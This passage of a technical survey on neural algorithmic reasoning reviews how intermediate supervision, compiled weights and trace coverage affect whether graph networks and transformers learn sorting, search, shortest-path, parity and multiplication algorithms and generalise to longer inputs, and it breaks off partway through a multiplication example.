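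Of the 64 reference runs, 5 finished at step 14 and 59 at step 15. This is about what we'd expect from inserting one item per step, because the last insertion changes nothing only if the last item is already the largest, which happens in about one list in 16.

The graph gives the network an easy way to reach the sorted order sooner than insertion sort would. In that order, each item's pointer goes to the largest item smaller than it. Every node receives a message from every other node, so in principle all of them could look for that item at the same time, without inserting anything. The experiment doesn't show that the network does this. Mylonas and Spyropoulos caution that an early solution does not establish which sorting procedure the network uses, or that the network has stopped computing. They also note that they applied the decoder at steps where it is not normally used. They conclude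 only that the early solutions and the poor hint accuracy together are evidence that the network does not closely follow insertion sort.

That conclusion seems right for the network they tested, but it might not hold after longer training. The loss curves cover 1,000 steps, a tenth of what Veličković and colleagues used, and the hints might have improved later. The test also involves no intervention, so it does not show which internal numbers the final answer depends on.

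Debugging becomes harder because the first wrong hint no longer marks where the computation goes wrong. Suppose the network predicts the wrong pointers at step 3 and still sorts the list. A developer using the usual method would look for a fault at step 3, although the network may have been carrying out a valid step of a different algorithm from insertion sort. If the same network fails on a list of 64 items, the wrong hint at step 3 is poor evidence about the cause, because the hints were also wrong on lists it sorted correctly.

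### Comparing a trained network with a compiled one

Correct hints give a developer the states that an algorithm passes through, but not the weights that would produce them. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) worked out by hand how to set the weights of a graph neural network so that it carries out a known algorithm exactly, without training. Other researchers had compiled programs into transformers this way. Saldyt and Kambhampati did so for two graph algorithms and compared the compiled networks with trained ones.

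One of the algorithms is breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting node. It reaches the start's neighbours in the first round, their neighbours in the second, and so on. Each newly reached node records the neighbour it was reached from, or the one with the lowest index if there are several.

The other is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths when edges have lengths. Each node keeps the length of the best path to it so far. In every round, it checks whether going through a neighbour would be shorter:

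$$d_v \leftarrow \min\left(d_v, \; \min_{u} (d_u + w_{uv})\right)$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge from $u$ to $v$. Suppose one edge of length 10 leads straight from the start to a node, and another route to it has two edges of lengths 3 and 4. The node's distance is 10 after the first round and 7 after the second.

Both algorithms suit a graph attention network, in which each node combines its neighbours' numbers using weights it assigns to them. In the compiled Bellman–Ford network, each node puts its weight on the neighbour that offers the shortest path. A node needs only four numbers: its distance, whether the search has reached it, the previous node on its path and its own index. The smallest version of the network has about 500 parameters.

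Saldyt and Kambhampati trained at least 128 networks for each of their baseline results and tested them on graphs larger than those used in training. Their experiments included depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up to try another.

| Algorithm | Trained with hints: average (best) | Trained without hints: average (best) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.82% (99.71%) | 98.74% (100%) |
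| Bellman–Ford | 86.59% (92.24%) | 90.14% (91.80%) |
| Depth-first search | 11.82% (21.04%) | 16.49% (20.61%) |

A compiled network scores 100% by construction, so on Bellman–Ford, trained networks usually fall about 13 percentage points short of what the architecture can do. Hints did not narrow this gap. The table shows no sign that hints help, but it is not good evidence that they do harm either, because the runs with hints used slightly different settings, which lowered some of the averages a little.

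The trained networks also differed from the algorithms internally. Networks trained on hints predicted the hints well only in the first few steps of a run, even for breadth-first search, where their final answers were nearly always right. The attention weights slightly resembled the compiled network's at the start and very little later. Across many trained networks, Saldyt and Kambhampati found that accuracy was not strongly related to how closely a network followed the algorithm. A developer therefore couldn't identify the faithful networks by choosing the most accurate ones.

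Neither comparison is conclusive about any one network. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that a network trained on breadth-first search may track which nodes it has reached but fail to decode this into the right hint. The compiled weights are also only one implementation of the algorithm, and another network could store the same distances in a different form. Similarly, Silva's neural processor chose operations that differed from the expected ones but had the same effect.

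Compiling the algorithm revealed a specific flaw in the architecture. In the standard network, edge lengths affect how strongly a node attends to each neighbour, but they are not included in the values the node receives, so the network has no natural place to add up a path's length during the search. A trained network might pass the lengths indirectly through its attention weights, or leave the adding to the final decoder. In either case, a developer would not find the running distance at each step.

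Saldyt and Kambhampati added layers that bring the edge lengths into each node's numbers. The average Bellman–Ford score rose from 86.59% to 90.67%, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 5.97 to 1.40 percentage points. The best score rose only from 92.24% to 92.72%. The added layers therefore made good solutions easier to find but didn't lead training to the exact algorithm. In tiny networks with four numbers per node, trained from 1,024 random starts, they raised the average from 38.97% to 74.38%. The best of these networks reached 88.77%, although the compiled network is a perfect solution in the same small space.

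A second modification added a bias to the attention scores, which makes it easier for a node to keep its state when nothing should change. On breadth-first search, it made no clear difference to full-size networks, which were already above 99% at the training size. It raised the average for the tiny networks from 81.60% to 93.32%. The size of the bias is fixed by the number of nodes, so a network that uses it cannot run on larger graphs.

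When Saldyt and Kambhampati further trained the compiled networks, whose weights were already correct, average accuracy fell to between 80% and 83%, although the best runs remained at 97.66% and 100%. The result depended heavily on the order of the training examples. Gradient descent can therefore undo an exact solution even when the training data come from the same algorithm, so a repair made by editing a network's weights may not survive further training.

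Changing the loss may make training favour the algorithm. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a sparsity penalty, which encourages solutions with fewer active weights. They proved that a graph network that minimises this loss on a small set of shortest-path problems carries out a fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps. If the loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, the network's distances are off by at most a constant multiple of $\epsilon$. In their experiments, gradient descent got close enough to the minimum for the networks to work on unfamiliar inputs. This fits Saldyt and Kambhampati's observation that compiled solutions are sparse while learned ones are often dense.

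### The case against hints

If hints neither improve the answers nor make the network follow the algorithm, developers could leave them out. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) argued for this in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*. They pointed out that people must design hints separately for every algorithm, and that the best design may depend on the network. A network without hints might also find a new way to solve the problem, which researchers could learn from.

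Their main objection is that hints can force a parallel network to work sequentially. A graph network updates all its nodes at every step, whereas a textbook algorithm usually changes one or two things at a time. Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, measured the waste by dividing the number of operations that an algorithm needs by the number of node updates that the network performs. Bubble sort needs about $n^2$ operations for a list of $n$ items. The network performs one of them per step and updates all $n$ nodes each time, so the useful share is

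$$\frac{n^2}{n \times n^2} = \frac{1}{n}$$

On a list of 64 items, only about one node update in 64 is useful. The network must learn to keep the other nodes' contents unchanged for thousands of steps, which is not trivial because every update can change every number.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also object that a network may learn the hints as a separate task. They trained networks on insertion sort with and without hints and compared the pointers after each step with the network's own final answer, using lists of 64 items. In the network without hints, almost all the pointers matched the final answer within the first few steps. The network with hints updated its pointers in a partly sequential order, as insertion sort does, but had not learned a clear relation between its intermediate pointers and its final ones.

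These results differ somewhat from those of Mylonas and Spyropoulos, whose hint-trained network showed little sign of following insertion sort. The experiments used different networks and list lengths, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Both suggest that the hints and the answer are weakly connected, as with the unused carry in the 47 + 38 example.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova then improved training without hints. They kept the part of the network that normally decodes the hints and feeds them back, but let it learn its own contents. For sorting and a few other tasks, they also added a term to the loss that uses pairs of equivalent inputs. The lists (2, 4, 6, 3, 7) and (10, 30, 40, 20, 90) have the same relative order, so any sorting algorithm based on comparisons takes the same steps on both. The extra term rewards the network for having similar internal numbers on the two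 lists at every step. This constrains the network's intermediate steps without specifying which algorithm it should use.

Other researchers defend hints and argue that the problem is how developers use them. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) observed that many different inputs lead to the same next step. For example, when bubble sort compares two items, the rest of the list is irrelevant. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, generates inputs that differ only in ways that don't affect the next step, and trains the network to predict the same step for all of them. It improved results on larger inputs up to threefold.

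The following scores are from Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's comparison on inputs of 64 nodes. Floyd–Warshall finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes.

| Task | Ordinary training on hints | Hint-ReLIC | Best new version without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 75.28% | 92.70% | 98.74% |
| Heapsort | 32.12% | 95.16% | 98.74% |
| Breadth-first search | 99.64% | 99.00% | 99.95% |
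| Bellman–Ford | 96.67% | 95.54% | 95.25% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 46.51% | 72.23% | 42.16% |

Even without the extra loss term, the new version beat ordinary training on hints in 14 of 18 tasks. But four of the 14 are different sorting algorithms, which are all the same task to a network trained without hints, so its score is the same for each. Hint-ReLIC beat the best version without hints on 10 of the 17 tasks where both had results. Hints can therefore help, but simply adding them to the loss is often not enough.

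A developer who drops the hints loses the correct intermediate values that made step-by-step debugging possible. The pairs of equivalent lists partly replace them. If the network's internal numbers differ between two lists with the same order, something is wrong, but the developer can't tell from the comparison which set of numbers is right or what either should have been. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova acknowledge that following a known algorithm may make a network easier to interpret.

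Engelmayer and colleagues propose keeping the hints but choosing an algorithm that suits the network. One such algorithm is odd–even transposition sort, in which many neighbouring pairs can swap at the same time. Odd rounds compare the items at positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while even rounds compare those at 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. On (2, 4, 6, 3, 7), the first round swaps the 6 and the 3, and the second swaps the 4 and the 3, which sorts the list. A list of $n$ items needs at most $n$ rounds, so the share of node updates that are useful no longer shrinks as the list grows.

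Engelmayer and colleagues compared parallel and sequential algorithms for searching, sorting and finding groups of mutually reachable nodes in a graph. Networks trained on the parallel versions needed much less training time and made better predictions, often by a large margin. This addresses the complaint about sequential steps, but the network can still bypass the hints by passing other information from step to step in its activations.

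### Restricting what passes between steps

A year after arguing against hints, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova published a network that relies on them. The network in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) allows each node and edge only a small, fixed set of states, whose meanings the hints define. At every step, it computes with ordinary activations, then rounds each node and edge to one of these states and discards the rest. Later steps can't use a private code instead, because they receive only these states and a few numbers that the network keeps separately.

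Those numbers, such as edge lengths, would lose information if the network rounded them to a few states. The network can use them only to break ties between otherwise equal neighbours. To change them, it picks from fixed operations such as keeping a number, adding one to it or passing it to a neighbour. In a shortest-path search, it has to learn when to add an edge length to a distance, while ordinary code does the addition.

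Each node also receives a message from exactly one neighbour at a time, which keeps its attention from being diluted as the graph grows. In an ordinary attention network, a node spreads its attention over all its neighbours, so each gets a smaller share in a larger graph. A network trained to pick out the right neighbour among 15 may then fail among 1,500.

Gradients can't pass through rounding, just as they can't pass through NPI's choice of program, so during training Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used a smooth approximation that they gradually sharpened until it was nearly the same as rounding. They trained with teacher forcing, which often lets errors build up when the network later runs on its own outputs. Here they don't build up, because once the network has learned the right transition, rounding removes any small error before the next step.

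They trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 1,600. The table compares the results at the largest size with those of a pointer graph network, the better of two standard networks tested. Prim's algorithm finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes.

| Task at 1,600 nodes | Standard network: nodes correct | Standard network: whole graphs correct | Discrete network: whole graphs correct |
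|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 23.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Shortest paths | 84.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Prim's algorithm | 66.8% | 0% | 100% |

On breadth-first search, the standard network got 98.5% of the nodes right but made at least one mistake on every graph. The discrete network was perfect on all six algorithms tested, at every size, and so was a single network trained on all six. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the rounding, the network did no better than the standard ones.

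The depth-first result also bears on why Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks did so badly at depth-first search. They proposed that gradient descent learns parallel algorithms much more readily than sequential ones. To test this, they gave breadth-first search a longer set of hints that covered one node at a time, and it still scored 92.90%. Simplifying the hints for depth-first search left its score at 11.66%. This is good evidence about the networks they trained, but Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete network learned depth-first search perfectly in 1,000 training steps, including on the CLRS benchmark's own 64-node graphs. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did change the hints slightly, to remove information that belonged to the graph as a whole rather than to any node. Still, a network can evidently learn a sequential algorithm if it has the right states and can't pass anything else between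 steps.

Because the states are finite, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could also check every possible transition, as Cai and colleagues had done for NPI, to guarantee correct results on graphs of any size. The relevant change for debugging is that the network's steps now have fixed meanings, which the next step has to use.

They also trained the discrete network on breadth-first search without hints, and it never reached a perfect score, even on validation data. In the best attempts, a network with $k$ available states tended to use them to label nodes by their distance from the start, so it worked mostly within the first $k$ layers of the graph and broke down beyond that. The correct method needs only two node states, to record whether the search has reached a node. This is some of the clearest evidence that the hints help, although it comes from one task and a network that is hard to train.

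The restrictions limit what the network can do in one step. A node that receives information from one neighbour at a time can't compute the average of all its neighbours, and for some of the benchmark's algorithms the network can't get from one hint to the next. The reference algorithm, rather than the network, determines the number of steps. Training isn't guaranteed to find the right transitions, although in practice it did so reliably.

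### Rebuilding insertion sort

Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied the same idea to insertion sort after finding that the standard network did not follow that algorithm. Their new network arranges the nodes in a chain, so each exchanges messages only with its immediate neighbours. This rules out the most obvious shortcut, in which every node receives information from the whole list at once. Here the values do move between nodes, and the network performs each inner-loop comparison as a separate step.

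Each node is in one of six states: $i$, $j$, $k$, both $j$ and $k$ (at the start of each inner loop), the node that will become $j$ next, or no role. In the (2, 4, 6, 3, 7) example, the 6 starts as $i$, the 3 as both $j$ and $k$, and the 7 as the next $j$, while the 2 and the 4 have no role. After each step, four small decoders turn the node's activations into a four-bit code for its new state, and only this code and the node's value carry over to the next step.

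The network does not have to learn how to compare two numbers. For each pair of neighbours, ordinary code supplies a comparison bit that says which value is larger. The network learns a gate $g_{uv}$ for each direction along the chain, which is 1 if node $v$ should take the value of its neighbour $u$ and 0 otherwise. The new value at node $v$ is

$$s_v' = \sum_{u} g_{uv}\, s_u + \left(1 - \sum_{u} g_{uv}\right) s_v$$

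where the sums run over the neighbours of $v$. When the 6 and the 3 have to change places, the gates between them are both 1, so each node takes the other's value. All the other gates are 0, and the remaining values stay put.

In the example, the inner loop ends when the network compares the 2 and the 3 at positions 1 and 2. The node at position 5, which holds the 7, must become $j$ in the same step, but information about the comparison can move only one position per step along the chain. Mylonas and Spyropoulos therefore added an extra node that gathers information from every edge and broadcasts a summary to all the other nodes within that step.

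They first expected the network to learn what this extra node should transmit, since it had all the information it needed and training already supervised every state and every value. It did not learn this, and it sorted 0% of lists correctly at the training length of 16 and at lengths 64 and 128, which were absent from training. They then added a loss term that trained the extra node to indicate whether the inner loop was continuing or ending. With no other change, the network sorted 100% of lists correctly at all three lengths.

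This comes closer to a complete debugging cycle than anything else in the work on the CLRS tasks. The researchers knew what the algorithm required at the end of each inner loop, suspected that one value was missing, supervised that value and saw the failure disappear. As with Cai and colleagues' recursive traces, the repair required retraining the network with different targets. The original hints had left out the value at fault, so comparing the network with those hints would not have revealed the fault directly.

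The result depends on much knowledge that Mylonas and Spyropoulos built in by hand. They chose the chain because insertion sort swaps neighbours, wrote down the six roles, supplied the result of every comparison, kept the values separate from the states, and identified the one global signal that the algorithm needs. The network only had to learn when to swap two values and which role each node should have next. They acknowledge that the design is specific to insertion sort, and that another algorithm would need its own graph, states and global signals.

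The perfect test scores also don't guarantee that the network will always be right. Unlike Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network, this one spreads its attention over several nodes or edges at once. The extra node has to pick out one pair of neighbours from the whole chain, and the pair's share of its attention may shrink as the chain gets longer. This caused no errors at 128 items, but it could in longer chains, and the tests don't show at what length.

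## Parity: what a finite set of traces leaves undecided

The rebuilt insertion-sort network sorted every test list, but the tests could not show how it would behave on much longer lists. Its behavior on those lists depends partly on whether the training traces contain everything it needs to handle them. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a way to estimate this before training. Their main example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s.

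### Compiling a program into a transformer

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a programming language with an interpreter and a compiler. The interpreter runs a program and records every variable at every layer. The compiler turns the program into the weights of a transformer that does the same computation, whereas Saldyt and Kambhampati worked out the weights of their graph networks by hand.

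A transformer keeps a list of activations for each position in its input, and here each position holds one digit. In every layer, attention copies information between positions, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), updates each position separately. ALTA gives each variable its own slots in the activations. A variable with two possible values gets two slots, and the slot for its current value holds a 1. All layers share the same weights, so the transformer repeats the same step, like a loop in code.

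One of the parity programs works from left to right. Each position has a variable called "parity", which starts as the digit at that position, and a variable called "done", which starts as 1 at the first position and 0 everywhere else. In each layer, attention fetches both values from the position to the left. If that position is done and the current one is not, the MLP adds the two parities, replaces a total of 2 with 0, and marks the current position as done. On the string [1, 0, 1], the interpreter records the following.

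| | Parity | Done | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | |
| After layer 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | The second position added 1 and 0 |
| After layer 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | The third position added 1 and 1 |

The output, [1, 1, 0], gives the parity of the string up to each position. The final 0 means the whole string has an even number of 1s.

ALTA breaks the MLP's work into rules, and this program has seven. One of them sets a position's parity to 1 if the position is not done, its neighbour is done, its own parity is 0 and its neighbour's is 1. Another sets the parity to 0 when both parities are 1, and another marks the position as done. The remaining four clear the fetched values before the next layer. The compiler gives each rule one unit in the MLP. If a rule has $k$ conditions and $m$ of them hold, its unit outputs

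$$h = \max(0, \; m - k + 1)$$

which is 1 when all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The unit's outgoing weights then subtract the old value from the activations and add the new one. In a compiled transformer, a developer can therefore find the exact weights that carry out each rule.

### Three parity programs

Shaw and colleagues wrote three programs for the task. The one traced above, which they call sequential with absolute positions, numbers the positions, and each position attends to the neighbour whose number is one less than its own. A version with relative positions follows the same steps but has no numbering, because each position attends directly to the one on its left.

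The other program, sum-and-modulo, needs only one layer. Its attention averages over a start marker, which has the value 1, and every 1 in the string, each of which has the value 0. If the string contains three 1s, the average is 1/4. The MLP converts this back into a count of three and outputs "odd". The MLP needs a separate rule for every possible count.

To train on a program's traces, the researchers ran the interpreter on each training string and recorded the correct MLP input and output at every position in every layer. They then trained an MLP to map each input to its output. This is a form of teacher forcing, since the MLP always receives the correct previous state.

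The main caveat is that gradient descent trained only the MLP. The compiler supplied all the other weights, so the model did not have to learn which positions to attend to or how to represent the variables. The experiment tests whether an MLP can learn a program's rules when everything around it is already correct.

The training strings had up to 20 digits, and the harder test strings had 21 to 40. For comparison, Shaw and colleagues trained ordinary transformers end to end in eight configurations. Guessing would score about 50%.

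| Training | Up to 20 digits | 21 to 40 digits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces, sequential with relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traces, sequential with absolute positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Traces, sum-and-modulo | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Answers only, best configuration | 100% | 65% | 52% |

All of these networks had perfect accuracy at the training lengths, so a developer could not have used that accuracy to tell them apart. With absolute positions, each position number has its own slot in the activations. No training example activates the slot for position 25, so the examples don't constrain how the MLP responds to it. The correct rules ignore the position number, but the MLP can't learn from the traces to ignore numbers they never contain.

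The sum-and-modulo network was correct on the many strings of 21 to 40 digits that contain 20 or fewer 1s, so length alone was not the problem. Strings with more 1s required rules for counts that had not appeared in training.

End-to-end training gave similar results. Transformers with relative positions had some success on longer strings, but only on those with no more 1s than the training strings. Slightly beyond 20, they began giving the same answer for every string with a given number of 1s, whether or not it was right. These outputs resemble those of sum-and-modulo, but Shaw and colleagues did not examine the activations to see whether the transformers were counting.

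### Predicting the gaps before training

Two of the three trace-trained networks failed, on different strings, because their training traces left different parts of the programs unused. Shaw and colleagues formalise this by calling a program's rules minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition from a rule, would change the program's behaviour on at least one training example. Software testers do something similar when they measure how much of a program's code their tests run.

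To connect this with training, Shaw and colleagues consider the loss

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{z} \lVert f_\theta(z) - f_{\hat\theta}(z) \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

where $z$ ranges over the MLP inputs in the traces, $f_{\hat\theta}$ is the compiled MLP, and $f_\theta$ is the one in training. The first term is the trace error, and the second is a penalty on large weights, whose strength is $\alpha$. They prove two theorems about the compiled weights $\hat\theta$.

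If the rules are not minimal, the compiled weights are not a strict local optimum, even when training adjusts one weight at a time. For example, if a rule never applies in the training data, shrinking its outgoing weights reduces the penalty, so gradient descent can erase the rule while the trace error stays at zero.

If the rules are minimal and $\alpha$ is below 1, the compiled weights are a strict local optimum in that sense. Shrinking any weight by a small amount $\epsilon$ reduces the penalty by $\alpha\epsilon$ but raises the trace error by at least $\epsilon$. Enlarging a weight raises the penalty and can't reduce the trace error, which is already zero.

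The second theorem means that a correct solution is stable, not that training will find it. It also doesn't cover changes to several weights at once. Still, the theorems suggest a test that requires no training:

1. Run the program on all the training inputs.
2. Delete every rule that never applied, and replace the settings for unseen symbols and positions with default values.
3. Run what is left on the test inputs.

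If the trimmed program still works, the traces cover everything the test inputs require. If it fails, the failures show what the traces don't cover.

Trimming removes the sum-and-modulo program's rules for more than 20 ones, and the absolute-position sequential program's settings for positions beyond the training length. It removes nothing from the relative-position version, because the string [1, 0, 1] alone uses all seven of that program's rules, and a string of a million digits would use the same seven. The program's MLP takes only four binary variables as input, so short strings already contain essentially every case it can receive, much as in Cai and colleagues' proof for recursive addition.

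The trimmed programs succeeded and failed on the same kinds of strings as the networks trained on traces, so the test predicted all three results. This is encouraging, but it covers only three programs for one task. Shaw and colleagues also simplified the procedure by assuming that no rule had unnecessary conditions. Their 884-rule program for adding whole numbers would be a good further test. When they trimmed it using only sums of up to three digits, it could still add numbers of any length, which suggests that short traces should be enough to teach it. But they report trace training only for parity, so this prediction is untested.

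The test helps a developer distinguish between two explanations for a failure on long inputs. If the trimmed program also fails, the developer needs different traces or a different program, and longer training on the same data is unlikely to help. If the trimmed program succeeds but the network fails, the fault is more likely in the training or the architecture.

### Why training on answers found a different program

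The networks trained end to end behaved like the trimmed sum-and-modulo program, which has 31 rules, even though the relative program has only seven, the fewest of the parity programs here. A network may therefore not learn the simplest program that fits its data, at least when simplicity is measured by the number of rules. Some of the transformers had 40 layers with shared weights, enough to run the sequential program on every test string, but the version with relative positions scored 54% on the longer strings.

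Shaw and colleagues suggest that end-to-end training favours programs that need few layers, even if they have more rules. They found the same pattern on SCAN, a set of tests in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. In the hardest versions, the test commands need longer action sequences than those in training, or combine familiar words in unfamiliar ways.

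The ALTA program for SCAN works like a simple parser. For "jump twice", it places "jump" on a stack and replaces it with a symbol for a complete phrase. It then adds "twice" and combines the two into a larger phrase. After building a tree for the whole command, it moves through the tree and writes out the actions. The program is correct on every example, and the version trimmed to the training set still scores 100% on the hardest tests. But it takes many small steps, so the longest examples can need up to 512 layers.

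The transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained end to end scored between 1% and 13% on those tests. Even those with a two-layer encoder and a two-layer decoder fitted the training data, so some much shallower method fits the same examples. Extra layers did not help, and in one configuration accuracy on longer sequences fell from 11% with two layers to 5% with 256. Training on answers alone failed here, and Shaw and colleagues did not test whether traces from the parser would have prevented the failure.

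Another possible remedy is to add a penalty for complexity to the loss. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) uses a term that measures how many bits it takes to describe a network's weights. On parity, a transformer that started from compiled weights needed about 870 bits and was 100% accurate on longer strings. One that started from random weights needed about 2.8 million bits and was 60.4% accurate, barely better than the 56.4% from ordinary training. The correct program had a much lower loss, but gradient descent did not find it. Even when a developer knows that a better solution exists and has a loss that favours it, they still need something like traces to guide training to it.

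### A rule with no last case

Developers can collect only a finite number of traces, but most algorithms should work on inputs of any size. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* connects this problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone has never added a number as large as 57. Their past sums fit both ordinary addition and "quus", an operation that gives the usual sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Nothing in those sums determines whether 68 + 57 should be 125 or 5. Traces rule out more alternatives because the steps have to match as well as the answers. But a procedure that follows the intended algorithm for 40 steps and then does something different still fits every trace of 40 steps or fewer.

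The paper tests this with a simple rule. A transformer reads a sequence of positive and negative numbers and must report after each one whether all the numbers so far have been positive. The training sequences contained up to 40 numbers, and the test sequences up to 100. Some networks learned only from the answers, while others learned to write out a trace first, giving the previous truth value, the next number and the new truth value at every step. The trace-trained networks remained accurate on longer sequences, but their accuracy still collapsed eventually.

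The researchers take this as support for Kripke's point, but there is also a more ordinary explanation. The update rule has only 396 cases (two truth values times 198 possible numbers), and the networks trained on about 256,000 sequences, so they probably met every case many times. Sequence length changes how far the network has to look to find the next number and the previous truth value, and these networks used absolute position codes. The trace of a 100-number sequence extends into positions that the training traces never reached, which is similar to the situation of the parity program that failed beyond 20 digits.

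The paper does not repeat the experiment with relative positions, so it can't separate these explanations. Another of its experiments does show that position codes matter. A small language model trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits got every sum of 23- or 24-digit numbers wrong, but it got 34% right with codes that marked each digit's column.

A developer can't assume a model is following a procedure just because its instructions spell the procedure out. The researchers gave the language model Qwen3-32B a complete recursive procedure for addition and asked it to write down every intermediate state. Its accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit sums to 39% on 35-digit sums. Of the 90 five-digit sums it got right, only 24 had a fully correct record of the steps. When adding 55900 and 40560, it recorded states that lead to 100000 and then gave the correct answer, 96460. Nobody had trained the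 model on such traces, so this is not a test of intermediate supervision.

In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) asked how long the training examples must be to rule out every wrong continuation. They assumed an ideal learner that receives the correct answer for every string up to a certain length and finds a program of limited size that fits them all. Only finitely many programs are that small, so some length must be enough. But they proved that, for an idealised transformer with two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the program's size. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this.

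The result is less severe for transformers that compute with fixed precision, as real ones do. Yang and colleagues showed that a sufficient length can then be computed, but that it grows exponentially with program size in the worst case. These proofs concern learning from answers. Traces can distinguish programs at much shorter lengths, since a three-digit string is enough to use every rule of the best parity program.

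### Certifying a network from examples

A developer might hope to confirm that a trained network is correct by testing it on enough examples. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how many examples that would take. To be certain, the tests have to rule out every incorrect function that a network of the same kind could compute.

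The proofs cover circuits made of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set level. For example, two gates are enough to build a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of its 20 inputs is 1 or when all of them are. If a developer knows that a circuit meant to do this has at most two gates, 232 well-chosen examples prove it correct. If it might have three, the developer has to test all 1,048,576 possible inputs.

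An extra gate can recognise one particular input and override the answer for it. Every input has a three-gate circuit that is wrong only on that input, so each test rules out only one of these circuits. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that the same problem affects every function that such circuits compute with at least two layers of gates. Allowing one more gate than the function needs makes the number of examples required grow exponentially with the number of input variables. For transformers, the equivalent is one extra attention head in the last layer and six extra activations at each position.

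Even if the developer can tolerate a modest number of errors, certification still takes exponentially many examples. A manageable number is enough if the developer can tolerate errors on a fixed share of all inputs, such as 1%, but for a circuit with 20 input bits, that allows more than 10,000 errors.

Checking intermediate values would not remove the difficulty either. In the transformer version of the proof, the override acts only at the end and leaves all the original activations unchanged. The steps would therefore be correct on every input, and the answer would be wrong only on the rare inputs that trigger the override. A developer who found such an input could infer that the fault came after the last checked step, but would have to find one first. Reading the weights could reveal the extra head, so the theorem applies to testing by example but not to every way of checking a network.

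These are worst-case results, and training may rarely produce such well-hidden faults. To find out what it does produce, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small transformers to accept or reject a proposed sum of two binary numbers. They used intermediate supervision to make the networks as reliable as possible. Besides the final verdict, the loss had terms for each column's sum before the carry, its sum including the carry, the outgoing carry and the correct digit. The networks received none of these column values during testing.

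The researchers accepted a network only if it passed two checks without a mistake, one on training data and one on validation data. Most of these checks used 20,000 pairs of numbers, each with the correct sum and every version of that sum with one wrong bit. The researchers then tested 150 accepted networks at each size on a much larger set.

| Bits in each number | Test examples | Networks with errors, out of 150 | Median errors in those networks |
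|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

Even at 12 bits, 106 of the 150 networks made no errors on nearly 59 million examples, and the worst made 292 errors. But the networks with errors had passed the same checks as the others, and they tended to fail on different inputs. At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty networks shared an error. Ten well-chosen examples would have exposed all ten networks, but a developer sampling at random would have needed 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 examples for a 95% chance of catching every one.

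Many of the errors involved the highest bits of the sum. A smaller test set, limited to correct sums and those with an error in one of the top three bits, still contained 80% of the distinct inputs that had caused errors at 12 bits. A developer could use a pattern like this to choose better tests, although one of the 44 faulty networks made no errors on the smaller set.

Intermediate supervision helped train these networks but was not used to check them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest that access to intermediate computations could help developers choose test inputs and detect errors that are hard to find from the final answers. They did not compare the faulty networks' carries with the correct ones, so it is unknown whether the wrong verdicts began with a wrong carry, or whether wrong carries could have revealed the fault on inputs that the networks still got right.

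## Multiplication: finding and fixing a fault during training

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) started with a transformer that could not learn to multiply, looked for the intermediate value it was missing, and then trained it to compute that value. Of the cases in this report so far, this is the closest to ordinary debugging.

### The value that each column needs

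Long multiplication as taught in school multiplies by one digit at a time and adds up the rows. Bai and colleagues used an equivalent method that works column by column. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that 12 has $a_0 = 2$ and $a_1 = 1$. The column sum adds every product of two digits that belongs in column $k$:

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

Adding the carry from the previous column, $r_{k-1}$, gives the running value $\hat{c}_k$. Both the answer's digit $c_k$ and the next carry $r_k$ follow from it:

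$$\hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

For 12 × 34, the running values are 8, 10 and 4, and the answer is 408.

| Column | Products | Column sum | Carry in | Running value | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 and 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
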